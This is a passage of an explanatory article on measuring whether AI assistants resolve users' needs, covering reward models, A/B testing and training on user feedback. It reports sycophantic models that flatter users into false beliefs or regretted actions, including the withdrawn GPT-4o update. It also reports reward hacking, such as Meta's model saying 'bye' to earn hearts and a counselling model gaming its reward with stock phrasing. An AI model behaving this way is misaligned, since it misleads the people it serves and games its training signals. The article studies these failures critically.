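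3. Each annotator answers the questions, and the assistant replies again.
4. The annotators judge whether the final answer is the one they wanted. The option that works for the largest share of them wins, and a direct answer wins ties.

Suppose five people ask who won the football championship. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. Answering about American football right away satisfies three of them, for a score of 60%. If the assistant first asks which sport they mean and then answers four of them correctly, asking scores 80% and is preferred. If all five meant American football and both approaches satisfied everyone, the direct answer would be preferred, so the assistant wouldn't learn to ask needless questions.

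In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators, using existing datasets that list several acceptable answers to each question. They first trained three small models to ask clarifying questions. They then trained them further on preferences between possible questions, which came either from a reward model that had learned from over 3.8 million ratings of single replies or from the answers that followed. The figures below are F1 scores out of 100, comparing the final answers with those the simulated users wanted:

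| Training | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Gemma-7b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks a question first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus preferences from the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus preferences based on the next answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by the next answer beat the reward model by about four to six points for all three models. The reward model helped Llama2 somewhat but made little difference to the other two, so it was a weak guide to which questions would be useful.

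The reward model ranked only questions, so the comparison doesn't test whether it would have ranked a direct answer above a question. Zhang and colleagues' explanation for why assistants guess is plausible, but this experiment doesn't confirm it or rule it out.

The simulated users also had an advantage over real people, because GPT-4 wrote their replies with access to the desired answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that stated the answer, but others could still have contained hints. This might explain why asking a question also helped on unambiguous requests, where it raised Llama2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 after training on the next answer.

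Models improved less when they could choose between asking and answering. Llama2 scored 24.3 overall when it had the choice, compared with 32.8 when it always asked. It was only slightly better than chance at recognising when a direct answer would do (62% against 55%).

Zhang and colleagues looked only one question ahead, while CollabLLM's reward covers more of the conversation. Both training methods still need a test of whether the user ended up with the right answer.

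### Replies that people like too much

Ratings can also be misleading even when the rater has all the relevant information, because some people prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that would serve them better.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in Claude.ai conversations. They studied "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or take actions they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

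Claude Opus 4.5 rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on their potential for false beliefs and other harms, using the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

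More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. On a four-level scale, this is a loose test, since a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that humans didn't rate severe. The figures are more useful for comparing topics than as exact rates.

To see whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. The pattern changed when there was evidence that the harm had happened:

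| Evidence in the conversation | Share of thumbs up |
| --- | --- |
| The user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user made a judgement that didn't reflect their values | Well below average |
| The user took an action that didn't reflect their values | Well below average |

This makes sense, because people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false. The evidence for the other two often included users saying they regretted what they had done, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it.

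The study can't show how the same users would have rated different replies. People who ask Claude to confirm their suspicions may be more generous raters. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so rating conversations instead of single replies would not remove the problem.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model. They wrote 3,600 prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the disempowering ones. They then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from sets of up to 32, a method called best-of-N sampling.

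Suppose half of the possible replies to a prompt are disempowering, and a model picks one reply from a set of four. If it always ranks disempowering replies lower, it will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. If it always ranks them higher, it will pick one about 94% of the time. If its ranking doesn't depend on whether a reply is disempowering, the share stays at 50% however many replies it chooses from.

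When the preference model chose from more replies, the share of disempowering ones neither clearly rose nor clearly fell. So the model didn't favor these replies the way users who gave thumbs up seemed to, but it also did little to filter them out. The prompts were artificial, and the labels were noisy enough that the true effect could have been different.

Experiments give clearer evidence about what people prefer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. They found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

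In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. The table gives the effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales:

| | One reply (804 people) | One reply (801 people) | Conversation (800 people) |
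| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People preferred the sycophantic version whether they rated one reply or a whole conversation. The effects were smaller in the conversations, but length may not be the reason, because the real conflicts discussed in them were also deliberately ambiguous and fairly minor. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

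These findings are limited as evidence of harm. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but did not test a neutral reply. All the participants lived in the United States.

A flattering conversation gives an unreliable answer to a user who wants to know whether they behaved badly. But it does meet the need of a user who wants reassurance, and a measure of resolution would correctly count that as a success. A developer who worries about the effect on the user's relationships has to measure that separately.

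In the study by Wen and colleagues, judges also approved wrong answers, but they had too little time to check them. Extra time might not help someone who enjoys being agreed with. Developers who train on such approval can make the problem worse, as OpenAI apparently did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### Reward models for whole conversations

These problems may come from the usual training data, and a reward model could perhaps learn to judge whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to train one to do so in *MUSIC*. They pointed out that the two conversations in a typical training pair are identical until the final reply, so a reward model gets little practice in recognising problems that develop over several turns.

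MUSIC creates pairs of conversations whose continuations differ throughout. It takes the opening of an existing conversation and has Gemini 1.5 Pro play both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns, in two versions. In the better version, the assistant answers each request normally. In the worse one, it invents a slightly different request at each turn and gives a good answer to that instead, so its replies are fluent but don't address what the user asked.

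Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones to train the MUSIC reward model. They compared it with a model trained only on the ordinary pairs by using each to choose an assistant's replies over three turns, from two, four or eight candidates per turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC model, and its lead generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests single replies, also rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

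Better training data can help, and it didn't make the model worse at judging single replies. But Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new training pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the results, so the MUSIC model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Nobody checked whether the conversations met a user's need. The model also had to choose each reply before the user responded, so it had no more information about the rest of the conversation than an ordinary reward model.

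Hong and colleagues' results don't support the idea that scoring whole conversations is a better guide to resolution than scoring single replies. From their figures, the rank correlation between the reward model's scores and resolution works out to 0.68 when the model compared whole simulated conversations, lower than the 0.86 for single replies. With only seven assistants, that difference could easily be chance.

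PersTurnBench (Wang et al.) also argues for scoring single turns. A few replies often decide whether a user is satisfied, and a score for the whole conversation can dilute their effect and can't show which reply was at fault. It therefore seems best to use outcomes to find the conversations that failed, and per-turn scores to help find where they went wrong.

### Failures that outcome measures also miss

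Some missed failures are not the assistant's fault. A traveller might receive a perfect letter and never send it, or the agency might go bankrupt before paying. In τ-bench conversations with real people, most of the failures came from the user's side. If a reward model gave good advice a high score in such cases, the score was an accurate measure of the advice.

Suppose the developer reads all 400 failures in the invented log and finds that the user or another company caused 30 of the 120 high-scoring ones and 20 of the 280 low-scoring ones. Leaving these out lowers the missed-failure rate from 30% to 26% (90 / 350). The developer should make this correction carefully, because the assistant is partly responsible if confusing instructions often keep users from sending the letter.

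Outcome measures have gaps of their own, and some are the same as those in the scores:

| What went wrong | Measures likely to miss it | Measures more likely to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user left out a fact without knowing that it mattered | A survey on the same day, labels for follow-up messages, a judge without specialist knowledge | A later survey, a test with a known answer |
| The assistant guessed what an ambiguous request meant | A survey, if the user doesn't notice the wrong guess | Simulated users who make the same request with different goals |
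| The assistant flattered the user | Satisfaction surveys, return visits, checks that a task was completed | An experiment that measures the user's later judgements or actions |
| Good advice led nowhere because of the user or another company | A judge who reads only the transcript | A record of what finally happened |

Flattery is the hardest of these to catch with the usual measures. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so a developer who treats return visits as a sign of success would count the harm as an improvement. Surveying users later may not help either. Most users who had adopted false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data still held them at the end of the conversation, and they might well give the same answer a month later.

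## Using resolution measures in live experiments and training

A developer can compare two versions of an assistant with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each real user to one version and measures which version resolves more needs. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance and by the version they get. Such tests are worth running because developers are poor judges of their own ideas. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

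### Assigning versions by user

The software could instead pick a version for each conversation. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of programming agents, used this method, so the same person could get several versions. The method works less well for needs that take more than one conversation. Suppose version A wrongly addresses the traveller's letter to the airline, and the traveller returns five weeks later and gets version B. The agency's deadline has passed, so B will probably fail because of A's mistake. If versions are assigned by user, the same version handles every conversation about a need.

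It also complicates the statistics, because conversations with the same user, like repeated answers from one trial participant, are not independent. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) treats each user as a cluster of related observations. If every user has m conversations, and the correlation between any two conversations of the same user is ρ, the standard formula, which assumes independence, understates the variance of the success rate by a factor of:

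1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each version has 1,000 users with ten conversations each, a resolution rate of about 60% and a correlation of 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the 10,000 conversations provide as much information as about 3,570 independent ones. The standard formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for the difference between the versions, but the correct margin is 2.3, so a two-point gain would wrongly appear reliable.

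Real users differ in how many conversations they have. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes a common solution, the delta method, which needs only two totals per user. If user i has Nᵢ conversations, of which Sᵢ met the need, and R is the overall resolution rate, the developer calculates dᵢ = Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ for each of the k users. Then:

standard error of R ≈ (standard deviation of d) / (average N × √k)

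If the rate is 60%, someone with nine successes in ten conversations has a d of 9 − 6 = 3. That person counts as one observation in the formula, however many conversations they had.

An A/A test, in which both groups get the same version, can reveal mistakes in these calculations. With the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of A/A tests should show a significant difference. In the example above, about 24% would show one if the uncorrected formula were used. Kohavi and colleagues call A/A tests their most useful tool for finding faults in a testing system. They also recommend comparing the sizes of the two groups, because a split that clearly differs from the planned one usually indicates a bug.

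### Measures to read beside the main one

Before the test, the developer should choose a primary measure, such as the share of needs resolved within a set period. But a version of the assistant can improve that measure and still serve users worse, for example by taking twice as long or giving a few of them dangerous advice. Secondary measures should cover these possibilities.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) shows how a second measure can change the interpretation of the first. It compared two designs of an assistant that can pass users to human staff, with about 1,300 users in each group:

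| | Old design | New design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies that sent the user to staff at the user's request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Replies that offered to connect the user to staff | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Actual hand-offs to staff | 8.56% | 8.20% |

The first two rows could mean that the assistant had become better at solving problems, or that it had made staff harder to reach, as in the "doom loops" that New York wants to ban. The third row makes the second explanation less likely, because users still reached staff about as often. It also means the new design had not clearly saved staff any work. The share of users who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the study treated the rise as only suggestive.

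Each added measure also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent secondary measures and a 5% threshold for each, the probability that at least one shows a significant change by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The plan should therefore state which changes would stop a release and how large they must be.

If the primary measure comes from a conversation classifier, the developer should check the classifier's error rates on both versions of the assistant, since it may miss more failures in the version that sounds more confident.

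### Bing's profitable fault

During an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like an improvement by the company's own measures.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again because the first results were bad, and clicked more advertisements because the advertisements were now more useful by comparison. Over time, these users would leave for a competitor.

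To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into parts. Since the design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, only two parts can change:

queries per user = queries per session × sessions per user

Sessions here end with the usual 30-minute time-out. Kohavi and colleagues don't report how each part changed, but invented figures show how a fault could raise the total:

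| | Before the fault | With the fault | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.3 | +15% |
| Sessions per user | 10.0 | 9.6 | −4% |
| Queries per user | 20.0 | 22.1 | +10% |

When a search engine gets worse, total queries can rise because people need more queries to complete a task. This increase can hide a smaller drop in how often they come back. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's main measure, reasoning that satisfied users return. A fall in queries per session is good only if people still complete their tasks, since it can also mean that they are giving up.

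A chat assistant needs one more part, because a user can also return when the assistant has failed:

messages per user = messages per conversation × conversations per need × needs per user

A count of conversations per user combines conversations per need and needs per user. It goes up if the traveller opens a second conversation about the same refund (more conversations per need), which is a bad sign, but also if the traveller comes back to plan another trip (more needs per user), which is probably a good one. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user for much the same reason, but had no good way to identify tasks. A language model can now group conversations by need, though it makes some errors.

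Even needs per user can mislead, since flattery also brings people back.

### Training on "Love" reactions

An A/B test compares a few versions of the assistant, but training searches much more widely because the model produces many replies and shifts towards whichever kinds score highest. A measure that correlates with resolved needs among ordinary replies may stop doing so once the model has learned other ways to raise the score, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

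*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents a case at Meta in unusual detail. Users of the company's assistant can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, but for a popular assistant that is still a lot of data.

The researchers first checked whether these reactions were related to lasting satisfaction, using whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for factors such as the number of messages sent. Users whose share of replies with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The link is weak, since 8% higher odds would mean a chance of staying of about 42% instead of 40%. It may also reflect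 the users more than the replies, because cheerful or enthusiastic people might both send hearts and come back.

They then trained a reward model to predict the chance of a Love reaction, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. To test it, they used it to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in reactions when users had tried each version.

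None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn Love reactions, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay reliable under such training. The comparison also used tests that had already run. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) checked its own predictor of user engagement more strictly, by fixing the predictor and then comparing it with later A/B tests. It still used randomised tests as the evidence for launching a change.

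Finally, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model with reward models for helpfulness, safety and Love. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety the same and varied only the weight for Love. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
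| Change in Love reactions from real users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise, from about 1,000 to 1,280 reactions per million replies, is too large to be chance, but the 9.7% rise is less certain. Han and colleagues calculated its significance as if every prompt were independent, although they had assigned versions by user. If correlation between prompts from the same user raised the variance by more than about 17%, the 9.7% rise would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

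The researchers describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model of the kind described at the start, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. Taken at face value, a difference of 0.25 means the baseline's reply would be preferred to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, according to the helpfulness model.

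The word "bye" shows how the model raised its score. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, because people often send one as they leave. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving, and when one user kept typing gibberish, it repeatedly replied "bye". Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which is worrying for an assistant that needs to find out who took the traveller's payment.

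Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and that training mainly made the tone more cheerful. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. An assistant that rushes users to end conversations could also score better on other measures, since its conversations would be shorter and have friendly endings. A classifier that looks for polite endings might well count these conversations as successes.

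### Thumbs data and the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably amplified the problem, it thought, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company did not say how much each change had contributed.

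Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) also reports that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The return rate, which is close to Bing's sessions per user, had by then become an important measure at the company. In this test it favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

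Despite the complaints that followed, the test may have been right about what most users liked, since the loudest complainers may not have been typical. The larger problem was that liking a model and returning to it don't show whether its answers were good. Going back to the previous version didn't fully solve this either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called too sycophantic.

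OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) came close to defining resolution when it said the company cared whether users leave "having done what you came for". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but also said that OpenAI watches whether people return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Resolving users' needs can serve that goal when people return because their last problem was solved, but the two aims conflict when people return for companionship.

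Some users seem to value an assistant's companionship. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some of them protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold (Fortune, 2026).

### Crediting a reply for what comes later

The signals at Meta and OpenAI rewarded replies for users' immediate reactions. *CollabLLM* instead rewards a reply for the conversation it leads to. For each reply in training, the method works as follows:

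1. Take a conversation so far and a goal that the simulated user knows, such as an article to write or a program that must pass certain tests.
2. Let the model write a possible reply.
3. Have a simulated user and the model continue from that reply for a few turns, several times over.
4. Score each finished conversation.
5. Average the scores and give the result to the original reply as its reward.

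Training then makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The score in step 4 has three parts:

score = task success − length penalty + judge's rating

Task success compares the final result with a reference answer. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model gives a rating from 0 to 1 for qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

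In the traveller's case, one possible reply explains the airline's form and another asks how the traveller booked. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

| | Explains the form | Asks about the booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated conversations that succeed | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
| Average length penalty | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average judge's rating | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Reward | 0.25 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.75 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.15 |

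The clarifying question earns the higher reward even though it provides no help by itself. In a similar real example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and the other asked about the details. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the code was wrong and the question wasn't an answer. The question scored clearly higher only when simulated continuations of the conversation were used. Simulating two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

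However, the formula gives a failed conversation with a short transcript and a high rating (0 − 0.2 + 0.9) the same score, 0.7, as a successful one with a long transcript and a low rating (1 − 0.5 + 0.2). As with PARADISE, a developer who cares about resolution should report task success separately.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and tested it with simulated users. For the version that did best overall, 13.0% of programs worked and 16.5% of maths problems were solved, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the same model prompted to ask questions.

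In the *CollabLLM* study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three randomly assigned assistants. *CollabLLM* raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Participants rated the interaction every three turns, and the original model's ratings fell later in the conversation while *CollabLLM*'s rose. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

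This is good evidence that people preferred working with the trained model. But participants judged their own documents, so the study measured whether they felt their needs were resolved. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the time savings may not apply to people who can leave when they are done.

Learning to ask questions also had drawbacks. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original, but also in 28% of cases that were already clear, up from 10%. Some participants in the writing study complained that it made them repeat information.

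### Learning from the user's next message

Simulated users miss much of what real people do, so other researchers have trained on real follow-up messages. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a now long outdated social chatbot from Meta. They trained a separate model to predict each signal, such as whether the user would write back or whether the next message would be long or joyful. For each new reply, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates, and the researchers chose the one predicted to be most likely to produce the signal.

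| Signal | Net preference over baseline | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | | 17% | 9% |
| User writes back | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| Next message is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Net preference is the share of comparisons in which crowd workers preferred the new reply, minus the share in which they preferred the baseline's. Choosing replies that kept people talking did not improve quality by this measure, and seemed to make the bot more provocative. Using long answers as the signal produced the most popular replies, but those replies were somewhat more likely to be unfriendly. Small differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues point out that a bot that avoids controversy may steer users away from serious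 subjects they need to discuss.

The length of the user's next message is an even worse target for a task-oriented assistant, because a long message might be an enthusiastic new request or a detailed list of the assistant's mistakes.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints directly because they are more common than praise. In WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 labelled with SPUR, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. *DRIFT* keeps each reply that drew a complaint as the bad example. The current model then writes a new reply using the complaint as guidance, and this becomes the good example. After each round of training on these pairs, the improved model writes new good examples for the next round.

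With a 7-billion-parameter model and all the complaints, two rounds raised the score on WildBench from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that relied on replies users had liked lowered it to 37.9. On AlpacaEval 2, another test in which a language model compares replies, the win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. With a correction for reply length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer replies probably accounted for much of the gain.

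*DRIFT* also assumes, without checking, that the new reply is better than the old one, and it can learn only from failures that users notice. The traveller wrote "thanks", so the misaddressed letter would not enter the training data as a bad example.

### Gaming the reward over several turns

Training on whole conversations might make reward hacking harder, because a trick that works once becomes obvious when the model repeats it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with a model that acts as a clinical counsellor. The model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. A reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored each reply in the context of the earlier conversation, and the average score became the reward.

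The reward rose throughout training. The score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, rose at first and then fell, just as it had when the researchers trained the model on one reply at a time. The model also used some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. In the single-reply training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" had grown from almost none to about 60%.

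So training over several turns doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. However, the reward here was an average of scores for single replies and didn't include what the conversation achieved. The experiment doesn't show whether a reward based on a checked outcome, as in *CollabLLM*'s programming tasks, would be as easy to game.

Correcting the reward model didn't help either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the tricks to its training data, but the model trained against it found mostly different ones. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on the usual test (78.5% and 78.6%), so the test didn't reveal the problem.

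A second language model did help by reading samples of replies every five training steps and writing penalties for new tricks. In single-reply training, the final MindEval score was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without. The penalties reduce the damage, but only after a trick has become visible, and an incorrect refund deadline would probably not look like a trick.

### Safeguards

Baldo and colleagues could see the decline only because they had kept MindEval out of the training. A developer who trains on thumbs ratings or follow-up messages needs a similar independent measure, such as a set of tasks with known answers or a record of whether refunds arrived. The developer should stop training if the training score keeps rising while the independent measure falls.

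The independent measure tends to overstate the chosen version's quality if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each result has a standard error of one point. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score nearly two points above its true value. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on new tasks or new users before reporting its score.

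Delayed reports from users help reveal failures that take time to appear. After a release, the developer can keep a small random group on the old version and ask samples of both groups several weeks later whether their problem was solved. Differences in who answers can still bias the comparison. Delayed feedback can also improve training. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rated advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful assistants than immediate feedback did, while satisfaction stayed high. But the simulation has to get the consequences right. If it left out the agency's role, it would wrongly show the traveller receiving a refund from the airline.

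Finally, people should read conversations in which the measures conflict. Suppose a developer has both a rating and a later outcome for 1,000 conversations with each version:

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liked and resolved | 420 | 440 |
| Liked but not resolved | 80 | 160 |
| Not liked but resolved | 180 | 160 |
| Neither | 320 | 240 |

The share of liked conversations has risen from 50% to 60%, while the resolution rate has stayed at 60%. The number of conversations that users liked but that did not resolve their need has doubled to 160, and these are the ones to read first. A random sample from the other rows is also necessary, because both measures can be wrong about the same conversation.

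Reviewers need the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to the A/B test. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.
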